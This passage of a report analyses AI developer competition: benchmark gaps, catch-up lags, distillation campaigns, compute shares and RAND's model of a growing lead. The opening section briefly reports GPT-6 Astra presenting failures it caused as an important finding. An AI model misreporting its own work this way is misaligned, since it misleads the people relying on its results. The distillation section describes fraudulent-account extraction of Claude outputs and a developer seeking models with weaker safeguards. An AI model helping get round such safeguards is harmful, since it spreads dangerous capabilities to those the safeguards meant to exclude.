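GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie at the top of Epoch AI's index, but Fable 5.2 was 17 points ahead on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tests AI models on the organization's own tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Graders use a list of requirements that human work also has to meet, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model. In the previous round, the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye stress that such work is still a failure, because a person has to find and fix the mistakes. In one pilot experiment,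 GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, and then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

The gap between the two newest models can reasonably be measured in three ways. They are about level on the index and 17 points apart on the requirements. They do not differ in which tasks Epoch AI could now safely hand over to them, because neither model met the standard on any task.

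Other tests of professional work don't all favor Anthropic. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on their benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law, finance and biology, but they also find it bad at software engineering. The choice of fields therefore affects which developer leads, as it did for the previous models. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 on the general index but trailed it by three points on a version built from software engineering tests.

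The Remote Labor Index has produced some of the widest gaps. It consists of real freelance projects, from architecture to video animation, and the score is the share of projects in which human judges find the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports scores of 41.3% for that model and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Each project takes many steps and a client either accepts or rejects the result, so small differences in reliability can add up, as in the 100-step example. An earlier pair of models also showed a large gap. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of projects and GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%, although the Pro version of GPT-5.5 was within a point of Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index.

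The gap between Fable 5.2's 41% and GPT-6 Astra's 21% is largely the effect of comparing a new release with an older one. Fable 5.2 dates from November and GPT-6 Astra from September. Anthropic's table has no score for GPT-6.2 Astra, so it doesn't compare the best models on the same date. Anthropic's previous model, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9%, slightly less than GPT-6 Astra.

One model can also seem to do "twice as well" as another on a test where their scores are close. On a test of operating a computer, Anthropic reports 89.3% for Fable 5.2 and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The gap is about ten points, but GPT-6 Astra fails almost twice as often. Comparing success rates as a ratio makes gaps look large when scores are low, and comparing failure rates this way does the same when scores are high.

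### Public tests, new tests and special setups

A developer can do well on a public test because its model has seen the questions, or because its staff kept adjusting the model until the score went up. Both are harder with private tests. *How far behind are open models?* used about 110 measurements to compare open models' lag on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. The lag was four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the private ones. The researchers speculate that it is even longer for real work, since developers also train on the kinds of tasks that tend to appear in private tests.

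Some of that difference may come from how the models are tested. People who run private benchmarks often use outside companies to host Chinese models, to keep the questions secret, and those companies sometimes run the models badly. OpenAI has also had access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the benchmarks counted as private. Both factors would make open models look further behind than they are. The private figure is probably still closer to the truth, because preparing for the test raises scores on public benchmarks, but the true lag could be somewhat shorter than eight months.

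Changing the mix of tests in an index can immediately open or close a gap. When the testing company Artificial Analysis revised its index in September 2026, a gap between models closed even though the models had not changed. Epoch AI's re-estimates have also reversed the order of two models at the top. Indexes do eventually have to drop old tests. Amin (2026) found in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* that, in data up to March, the top five coding models were within 1.3 points of each other on a widely used coding test but 9.1 points apart on science questions. An index that dropped the coding test would show a wider, and arguably more accurate, spread.

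Anthropic's table of results for Fable 5.2 shows how much the gap depends on which tests are chosen. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6 Astra by 4.4 points on a coding test, 2.4 on a chart-reading test and 6.5 on a test of scientific work. It leads by 20.5 points on the Remote Labor Index, 35.1 on a robot simulation and 17 on a broad exam of expert knowledge. An index that averaged the first three tests would show a gap of about 4 points, while one that averaged the other three would show a gap of about 24.

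The size of the gap also depends on the software around each model. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. OpenAI reported a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, using an adapter that let the model keep its reasoning between steps. MindStudio, a software vendor, points out that OpenAI's chart compares this result with older models tested under less favorable conditions. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on an adapted setup but only 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, puts Fable 5.2 at 79% on the standard setup. OpenAI is therefore 21 points ahead if only its model uses an adapter, and about nine points behind if neither model does.

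MindStudio argues that the test with the adapter may be closer to real use if OpenAI's products normally preserve a model's reasoning as the adapter does. But if only one model gets its best setup, the results reflect the setup as well as the model. A fair comparison could give every model the same setup or give each one the best setup available for it. The Remote Labor Index takes the second approach. The Decoder reports that the models it tests work in the tools developers use every day, with up to 24 hours for each project and a second AI agent to criticize drafts.

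### When good enough is enough

A score with a ceiling can still be a good measure. Often, improvement beyond some point has no value, and then a gap that disappears near the ceiling no longer matters. Chess programs are still getting stronger, but a cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion, so someone who only wants to beat human players gains nothing from a better program.

Much everyday work with AI may be similar. Mowshowitz thinks Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but is better on difficult, complex or long tasks. Fable 5.2 scores nearly twice as high as Opus 5.5 on the Remote Labor Index. In a comment on *How far behind are open models?*, one developer says they sometimes choose a small open model over a frontier one because having to supervise it closely means they still understand the code.

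Usage data gives some support to this view. According to China Daily, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model over the 30 days to early October on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models. Price surely explains part of that, and OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, but many of them evidently didn't think the best available model was worth paying for.

The same argument applies to some dangerous abilities, where it only matters whether a model has the ability at all. It fails in direct contests, such as when a contract goes to the highest-scoring model or an attacker has to outwit a defender who is also using AI, because how good a model needs to be depends on how good its rival is. Fogelson and colleagues leave such cases out of their theorems because the reward depends on both developers' abilities. In these contests, the developer with more compute may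 still win every time, even when the two scores have almost converged.

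## Why do followers catch up so quickly?

The simplest reason is that any given level of ability keeps getting cheaper to reach. Estimates of how much the required compute falls each year range from about threefold to tenfold. If it falls sixfold, a developer could spend about $17 million to match a model that cost $100 million to train a year earlier, even if chip prices stayed the same, and many more companies can afford that.

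Cheaper training also helps the leader. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, separates two effects of greater efficiency: more developers can reach a given level of ability (the access effect), and every developer can reach a higher level on the same budget (the performance effect). A company that keeps spending $100 million gets a model that would have cost $600 million the year before. Existing abilities spread while the biggest spenders move on to new ones, so falling costs alone don't close the gap.

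They do imply a lag that can be estimated. Suppose followers learned every new method at once and differed from the leader only in having less compute, with both sides' compute growing at the same rate. The lag in years would then be

lag = log k / log g

where k is how many times as much compute the leader has, and g is the yearly growth of effective compute. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis that gave the United States about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14%, which makes k about 5.3. If effective compute grows 25-fold a year, the lag is six months. The slower and faster estimates of algorithmic progress give eight months and five.

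The actual Chinese lag has averaged seven months, about what one would expect from developers with fewer chips and nearly the same methods. The match may be partly luck, since national chip totals are a poor guide to the size of single training runs. It is harder to explain how these developers come to have nearly the same methods.

Gundlach and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that developers with small budgets, or "meek" ones, should eventually catch up on some measures. Their main example is validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text that it hasn't seen. Loss falls as a power of effective compute. If the meek developer's effective compute grows by a factor of a each year and the leader's by a larger factor b, the gap after t years, as Fogelson and colleagues restate it, is

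ΔL = A(aᵗC₀)^(−α) − A(bᵗC₀)^(−α)

Both terms shrink towards zero, so the gap rises to a single peak and then disappears, as it does on any score with a limit. With the growth rates used earlier and α at about 0.15, the gap peaks after roughly three and a half years.

### Published methods and open weights

Followers can read about many of the methods they need. In March 2026, Moonshot published a technical report on a way of passing information between a model's layers, four months before using it in Kimi K3. According to *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026), the company credits this and its other design changes with making K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as its predecessor, K2. Any American developer could have read the same report, so publication can also help those who are ahead.

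Open weights save a follower even more work. It can download a model that has already gone through pretraining, the long first stage of learning from huge amounts of text, and pay only for the later stages. Those stages now account for much of the progress. MIT researcher Shayne Longpre, in Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately*, describes developers improving existing models with further training, more time to reason and longer inputs, and releasing new variants every week or two. Soon after Z.ai released GLM-5 in February 2026, other people compressed it into a version that could run offline.

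Open models limit how far behind a competent developer can be. The best ones are about six months behind the best closed models, and anyone with enough chips to run and retrain them can use them as a starting point. Licences are a minor obstacle for most developers. Meta's Llama 3 licence, for example, requires only services with more than 700 million users to get special permission.

### Staff moves and proof that something works

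Researchers who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them, including which promising ideas failed. The best-known example is Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 and which now competes with OpenAI for first place. California, where both companies are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that would stop an employee from joining a competitor. The evidence that these moves help followers catch up is mostly anecdotal. They plausibly matter a great deal between American companies and less between countries, but both effects are hard to quantify.

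A follower also benefits from knowing that something can be done. Research is expensive partly because most ideas don't work, and a successful product shows competitors which idea to pursue. When OpenAI announced its first reasoning models, including o1-preview, in September 2024, it showed that scores rose with more reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and with more time to think. It didn't publish the recipe and hid the models' raw reasoning from users. About four months later, DeepSeek-R1 beat o1-preview on several benchmarks.

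That case can't show how much the hint alone helped. DeepSeek had its own research program, and OpenAI has told American lawmakers that DeepSeek trained competing systems on the outputs of American models. Most cases of rapid catch-up have the same problem, because a new product gives competitors both a hint and something to copy.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer sends a large number of prompts to one model, the teacher, and trains a weaker model, the student, to give similar answers. Each answer can contain a whole worked solution, so the student learns more from it than from being told whether its own attempt was right. The teacher can also write practice tasks for the student and grade its attempts.

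Companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission. Anthropic doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China, and it alleges that Chinese developers got around this by using resellers and networks of fraudulent accounts.

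In February 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three developers: over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June it accused Alibaba as well. Lawfare reports that this campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June and produced 28.8 million exchanges, using about 25,000 accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, gives much larger figures. The daily averages in this table assume that each campaign ran for the whole period stated:

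| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 0.4 million | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The June and September figures for Alibaba overlap, so they shouldn't be added together. DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's, though its total was smaller. The increase since February may reflect better detection as well as more copying.

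The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a developer learned. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their own models' work. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period. It kept at least some of the answers for training, but some of the requests only served customers. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected. Alibaba also had Claude help build its training systems, which could be worth more than the copied answers.

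OpenAI said in February that it too had been a target, and Google reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. In September, three American security agencies issued a joint warning about six Chinese companies. The agencies estimated that the companies had extracted billions of tokens, or word fragments, from American models since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk. They inferred from this scale that distillation is a critical part of China's industrial policy for AI, CyberScoop reports. It is unclear how much of the agencies' evidence came from the American developers, who have a commercial interest in the matter.

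### What the accused say

The Chinese government has both denied the accusations and defended the practice. In July, a Ministry of Commerce spokesperson said that the charges lacked any actual evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models for their own research (Chinese Ministry of Commerce, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, 2026). By September, the ministry was calling distillation "a common practice for mutual learning among AI models" and threatening countermeasures if Washington acted (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The charge of a double standard has some force, because American developers do distill models. But distilling a model whose weights the developer has released publicly is different from using false identities to access a closed one.

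The companies have said less. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. None of the six companies in the September warning immediately responded, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*.

A week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of large-scale distillation from Claude Fable 5, according to *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026). Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a world record. The Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 reported the exchange in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*.

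Xia's argument rules out very little. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that Anthropic had first released Fable 5 on 9 June, though restrictions on access followed within days. More importantly, a developer can add copied answers late in a model's training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

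Anthropic's account supports the charge that Moonshot copied from Claude much better than the White House's claim that it copied from Fable. In September, Anthropic described campaigns against its Opus models, which are less capable than Fable. The only attempt on Fable it described was by Z.ai, which gave up.

### How much does distillation explain?

Distillation probably accounts for a modest part of Kimi K3's ability. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers saw no evidence for the IP theft claims in July, although they spoke before Anthropic published its detailed account. According to 李, Dean Ball of OpenAI attacked Moonshot for releasing the model's weights but accepted that distillation couldn't account for its performance.

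The quantities support Ball. Huang Zhenxin, a Moonshot executive, told reporters that the company's new training method lets a model learn as much from 20 trillion tokens of data as it normally would from 40 trillion. Even if each of Moonshot's 23 million exchanges with Claude contained 10,000 tokens, they would total 230 billion, about 1% of 20 trillion. Copied answers on this scale can't replace pretraining, but they can have a large effect at the end of training, when a model learns to reason through problems and use tools. The campaigns mostly targeted those skills.

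Distillation also has limits. A developer that trains on a teacher's answers still needs its own chips and a pretrained student, and the answers don't reveal the methods that the teacher's developer will use for its next model. A developer that only copied would always trail by at least the time it takes to collect the answers and train on them. According to Anthropic, the teacher's safeguards don't carry over either, so a student can pick up dangerous knowledge without the training that makes the teacher refuse to share it. And developers can't distill a model they can't access. Anthropic has seen no attempts on its Mythos models, which aren't available to the general public.

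It is less clear whether copied ability is shallow. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports Kratsios's view that distillation produces models that "appear to match" American ones. Open models' longer lags on private tests and Kimi K3's weakness at hacking fit this view, but ordinary tuning to public tests would also explain them. Anthropic's experiments suggest that the gains can be broad, since a distilled student model can improve at biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges hardly mention them, because general reasoning helps with almost everything.

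### Imitation or diminishing returns?

Followers could catch up even if nobody copied anyone. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, model AI development as a contest in which each developer divides its investment among abilities such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. Its payoff is

payoff = average of σ(own ability − rival's ability) − cost of investment

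The average is over all rivals and abilities, with more weight on the abilities that matter more to users. The function σ turns a difference in ability into the chance of winning a head-to-head comparison.

In this model, every gap shrinks to zero if returns to investment diminish towards nothing and developers that are behind close at least some fixed share of the gap in each period. The second condition comes close to assuming the result, but Raman and colleagues show that it follows from competition if a developer that is far behind in an ability still has correspondingly good opportunities to improve it. The follower has these opportunities because it can still make the easy improvements that the leader has already made.

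Raman and colleagues then looked for this pattern in the Arena ratings. The data cover 106 occasions between March 2024 and September 2026 when one of 12 developers replaced its top-rated model. For every additional 10 points a developer trailed the best rival in a category, its next top model improved by an extra 4.8 points in that category. Some of this could be an illusion, since a developer whose model gets an unluckily low rating looks both far behind and quick to improve. The researchers corrected for this, and estimated from raw votes that it would account for only about one point per 10.

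The leader's gap over lower-ranked models also shrank between July 2024 and September 2026, by 53% for the tenth-ranked model and 66% for the fiftieth. Some of this may again reflect voters' difficulty in telling strong models apart.

A gap can be large because the developer is weak or because its best rival is strong. If the size of the gap were all that mattered, these would have the same effect on the developer's next model. Raman and colleagues tested this with a regression that, leaving out the adjustments for each developer, category and quarter, is

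new rating = 0.363 × own old rating − 0.078 × best rival's rating

A developer whose old model was 10 points weaker in a category had a new model only 3.6 points weaker, so it had made up most of the difference. A rival that was 10 points stronger predicted a new model 0.8 points weaker, which is indistinguishable from no effect. (The 0.363 is probably too low, because regressions like this understate persistence when there are only about nine releases per developer. Correcting it would leave less catching up, but it would still be substantial.)

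This result counts against the simplest explanation based on imitation. If developers mainly copied the best model in each category, a stronger rival would give them more to copy, so their next model should be better. Diminishing returns fit the result more easily because they depend on how much room the developer itself has left to improve.

But the test could easily miss imitation. Within the margin of error, a new model could still gain up to about 1.5 points for every 10 points of rival strength. The regression also removes anything that raised all the ratings in the same quarter, so if every developer copied a general advance like reasoning at about the same speed, the copying wouldn't show up. Raman and colleagues measured the rival just before the new model came out, but a developer would have collected its copied answers earlier, perhaps from an older model. And a developer that is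 weak at coding can learn a lot from any of several models that are good at it, so the strength of the best one may hardly matter.

Diminishing returns and imitation probably work together. Diminishing returns leave a weaker developer with easier improvements still to make, and papers, open models and answers copied from stronger models help it find them.

### What would slow followers down

Falling costs would help followers less if efficiency gains stopped, or if the newest methods worked well only on very large training runs. Slower efficiency gains would also hold back the leader, so followers would trail by more months, but the gap in ability would not necessarily widen.

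The supply of published methods and open weights depends on a few companies continuing to release them. If Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai kept their best models closed, as Alibaba sometimes does, smaller developers would lose their starting point, although Moonshot would be no further behind Anthropic. An American ban on Chinese models would instead hurt American startups. Nearly 200 of them have urged their government not to cut off access, according to the Chinese commerce ministry.

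Companies can slow the spread of knowledge through their staff by dividing up sensitive work, so that few people know the whole method, and by paying people enough to stay. But dividing the work makes it harder for colleagues to help each other. To stop competitors from learning that something is possible, a company has to hide the result itself, which usually means not selling it.

Developers are trying hardest to block distillation. Anthropic now shows summaries of Claude's reasoning instead of the original reasoning, looks for suspicious patterns of use and can require users to prove their identity. In Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, still in committee in June 2026, would restrict foreign access to sensitive American technology through cloud services, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic argues that tighter chip controls would also help, because large-scale distillation requires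 advanced chips.

These defenses work only if all the leading developers adopt them. Z.ai stopped trying to copy Fable's hacking skills after Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results, but then turned to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model because it judged their safeguards weaker. Longpre thinks distillation may be impossible to prevent entirely. Even if developers completely blocked the distillation of closed models, followers could still distill open ones.

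Diminishing returns would stop helping followers if the leader found a new way to improve models that again took few resources and that others couldn't yet copy. OpenAI did this with its first reasoning models.

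## Can computing power and revenue make a small lead last?

Followers can copy a method, but they have to buy or rent their own chips. With more chips, a developer can train larger models and test more ideas, and with more revenue, it can pay for more chips. If success keeps adding to these advantages, a lead of a few weeks could grow to several years.

### Who has the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers. The unit is the H100, a common Nvidia AI chip. The last column gives each developer's September 2026 rank on the general index of Artificial Analysis (2026).

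| Developer | Compute (million H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Place on index |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 2nd |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 7th |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 1st |
| Meta | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 3rd |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4th |

OpenAI had less than three times as much compute as SpaceXAI. If effective compute grows 25-fold a year and followers learn every method immediately, a threefold advantage in compute gives a lead of about four months. The differences in compute among these five are therefore too small to produce a long lead by themselves.

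Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the five developers' combined share of the world's AI compute at less than half. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips and rent from cloud companies. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of all AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A follower with enough money can rent from the same companies as the leader.

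The two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, are growing faster than the industry. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its 2025 spending. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, and its spending is growing faster than OpenAI's.

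Epoch AI works through what happens if this continues. Two companies that start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world's total triples, would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Even then, a follower whose compute triples each year would fall only about one extra month behind per year.

The two companies would also run out of other people's chips to rent. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world makes chips, and growth in chip production has slowed. Epoch AI reports that new capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with sixfold in 2023. Paying for faster growth would be hard, since spending on AI chips and data centers is already close to $1 trillion a year. In *AI data centers*, Epoch AI projected in June that the five big owners' capital spending would overtake the cash from their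 operations in the third quarter of 2026.

### What export controls change

The gap between countries is larger. About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, according to Epoch AI. This sevenfold difference implies a lag of a little over seven months, which is close to the actual lag.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. Because the lag depends on the logarithm of the compute ratio, even a large change in China's chip supply has a modest effect. Halving that supply would lengthen the lag by about two and a half months, and doubling it would shorten the lag by the same amount. Export controls can produce a lead of years only if they keep the ratio growing.

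Export controls might make a small lead last if they stop China from expanding its own chip production. Epoch AI finds that China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the semiconductor supply chain. Smuggling weakens the controls, but probably not by much. Trade data suggest that about $3 billion of chips reached China through Malaysia, which is roughly what Anthropic now spends on compute in a month.

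Export controls may hold China back more in running AI than in training it. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips account for much of the difference, so a country that can't buy them misses much of the gain. It could train a model close to the frontier but struggle to run enough copies of it.

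### Methods that work better at scale

These lags don't account for how some methods, such as the Transformer, help more in larger training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which algorithms had made language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, a figure taken from an earlier estimate.

First the researchers took a small Transformer, removed its newer components and measured how much more compute it needed to predict text equally well. Most components each saved less than half the compute. All the improvements together, including the switch from an older network design called the LSTM, made the small model only 7.9 times as efficient. Adding published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, such as better data, brought the total to less than 100 times.

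Then they trained both designs at a range of sizes and extended the trends to the size of notable models in 2023. At that size, the switch to Transformers multiplied efficiency by 352, a better balance between model size and training data multiplied it by another 3.7, and all other changes by 2.6. The combined gain was a factor of about 3,400, compared with perhaps 20 for a very small training run. Efficiency therefore doubled every year for developers who kept up with the growth in compute, but rose only about 30% a year for those who stayed at the smallest scale.

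At the rate the researchers give, a developer with five times as much compute as another would gain about 1.7 times as much from a switch like the one to Transformers. Rich developers are also more likely to find such methods, because an idea that helps only at large scale can look useless in a small experiment.

This finding is uncertain for three reasons. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and frontier models have thousands of times as many, so the study's largest estimates are extrapolations. The study also covers progress only up to 2023, before reasoning models. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which fitted trends to results from published models, tested for gains that grow with scale and found them negligible.

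*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts the finding and offers a simple model of an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses A for the quality of algorithms and T for training compute. If A is 10, a developer with a T of 2 gets a capability of 4, and one with a T of 8 gets 64, so four times the compute produces 16 times the capability. Neither developer would benefit from better algorithms until it had more compute.

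The same paper suggests a less worrying reading, in which researchers may have found methods that suit large scales because they were working with ever more compute. If so, developers short of chips would look for methods that suit small scales, and might find them.

Developers with less compute than the leaders differ widely in how much they have. DeepSeek-V3.2 used about 300 times as much compute as the notable 2023 models in Gundlach's calculation, so scale-dependent methods probably disadvantage universities and small startups much more than DeepSeek. Every serious developer already uses Transformers, so they no longer give one an advantage over another. The richest developers will gain a new advantage only if the next important method also improves with scale.

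### Does more compute buy a better model?

Among the leading developers, compute has not predicted rank well. Anthropic had about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 but took first place six months later. Google has underperformed most clearly. It owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, and DeepMind alone used about as much as OpenAI, but in September 2026 Google ranked seventh on Artificial Analysis's index, behind the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai.

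Part of the explanation is that Google has other uses for its chips. About half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and it needs more for products such as recommendations. The timing also hurt Google, since its next flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, came out in October. Google DeepMind then credited the model's above-trend score to more compute and organizational investment, according to Decrypt (October 2026). This is some evidence that compute can restore a company's position, but it comes from the company itself and doesn't separate the effect of compute from that of the organizational investment.

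Meta's recovery also depended on more than chips, which had not been enough before the company changed its staff and priorities. At the end of 2025 Meta owned more AI compute than OpenAI rented, but it used much of it to choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Its Llama 4 models had disappointed developers that spring. Meta then moved more compute to frontier AI and hired top researchers on very large pay packages, and by September 2026 it was in third place.

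xAI shows how quickly money can buy entry. Elon Musk founded the company in 2023, and in September 2024 its Colossus 1 became the largest AI data center in the world, as Epoch AI's records show. By March 2026 its best model was second in human voters' ratings. But xAI never led Epoch AI's index, and in 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. A developer that can't turn its compute into a leading model may end up supplying the leader.

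These cases suggest that a developer needs a lot of compute to be near the top, but that staff and organization determine how the top developers rank. The test is rough, because the compute figures are nine months older than the rankings and include chips used to serve customers.

### RAND's model of a lead that grows

Compute might matter more if being ahead reliably brought in more of it. The economist Tobias Sytsma modeled this for RAND using two economies, a leader and a follower, that both have artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any work humans can do). Sytsma calls a lead a decisive economic advantage if feedback keeps widening it until the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance.

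The model follows three gaps: in the quality of technology (Δx), in how widely each economy uses AI (Δz) and in hardware (Δh). They are differences between logarithms, so a gap of 1 means that the leader is 2.7 times ahead. Each year they change as follows:

change in Δx = φ + λx·Δx + β·min(Δz, Δh)

change in Δz = ξ + ρ·Δx + λz·Δz − τ·max(0, Δz − Δh)

change in Δh = ψ + μ·Δy + λh·Δh

Δy, the gap in income per person, is a weighted average of the gap in ordinary capital (30%) and Δx + Δz (70%). If hardware is scarce, Δh replaces Δz, because an economy can't use AI it lacks the chips to run.

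| Coefficient | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | Temporary head start in technology, use and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| λx | Whether a technology gap shrinks (negative) or feeds on itself (positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How fast a gap in use shrinks | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast a hardware gap shrinks | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider use improves technology | 0 to 1 |
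| ρ | How much better technology widens use | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage limits use | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much higher income speeds up hardware growth | 0.003 to 0.1 |

Suppose that the head start has faded, hardware is plentiful and gaps would shrink if left alone, so λx and λz are both negative. A gap in use of 1 can sustain a technology gap of β/|λx|, because at that size learning from use exactly offsets the decay. That technology gap can in turn sustain a gap in use of βρ/(λxλz). If the result is greater than 1, the loop returns more than it started with and both gaps grow. The condition for a lead to grow is therefore

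βρ > λxλz

The feedback between use and learning has to outweigh the decay. When hardware is scarce, this feedback runs through income and investment instead, and the condition becomes βμ > λx(λh + μ). A chip shortage slows the leader down, but it can also protect its lead if higher income lets it buy more chips than the follower can.

Sytsma illustrates the model with several cases, all with the same six-month head start:

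| Case | βρ | λxλz | Result over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall: leads decay fast and feedback is weak | 0.005 | 0.063 | The follower catches up |
| Intelligence explosion: a technology gap feeds on itself | 0.01 | −0.01 | The gap grows very large |
| Flywheel: leads decay fast but feedback is very strong | 0.81 | 0.04 | The gap grows very large |
| Stable gap: moderate decay and feedback | 0.08 | 0.023 | The gap persists but stays limited |

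Hardware is scarce in the stable-gap case, so the other condition applies. Under that condition, βμ is 0.010 and λx(λh + μ) is 0.015, so the gap shrinks even though its feedback is stronger than its decay. It shrinks so slowly that it would take about 30 years to halve.

### What the simulations found

RAND ran the model 4,000 times, varying the coefficients, the head start (3 to 24 months), and whether capital adjusts quickly or slowly. The table shows the share of runs in which the gap closes in the long run and the share in which the leader becomes 100 times richer than the follower within 20 years.

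| Head start | Closes (fast capital) | Hundredfold (fast capital) | Closes (slow capital) | Hundredfold (slow capital) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 46% | 24% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 53% | 22% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 57% | 20% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 62% | 20% | 58% |

A longer head start barely changes whether the gap closes, but it makes a growing gap much more likely to become extreme. In the remaining runs, which made up between 16% and 38% of the total, the gap was growing, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer.

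In 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, the technology gap was self-reinforcing (a positive λx). Another 80 runs depended on reinvestment in hardware, and only two depended on the flywheel alone, because growing use soon runs into a shortage of hardware. The runs with a positive λx took about ten years to reach a hundredfold gap, while RAND gives a median of about 14.5 years for the others.

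RAND also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times richer. The strongest package, which combined chip controls with limits on the leader's investment in hardware, prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the runs without self-reinforcing technology but only 12% of those with it. In reality, the leading country is the one imposing chip controls, which would add to its hardware advantage in the model.

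### Why these shares are not probabilities

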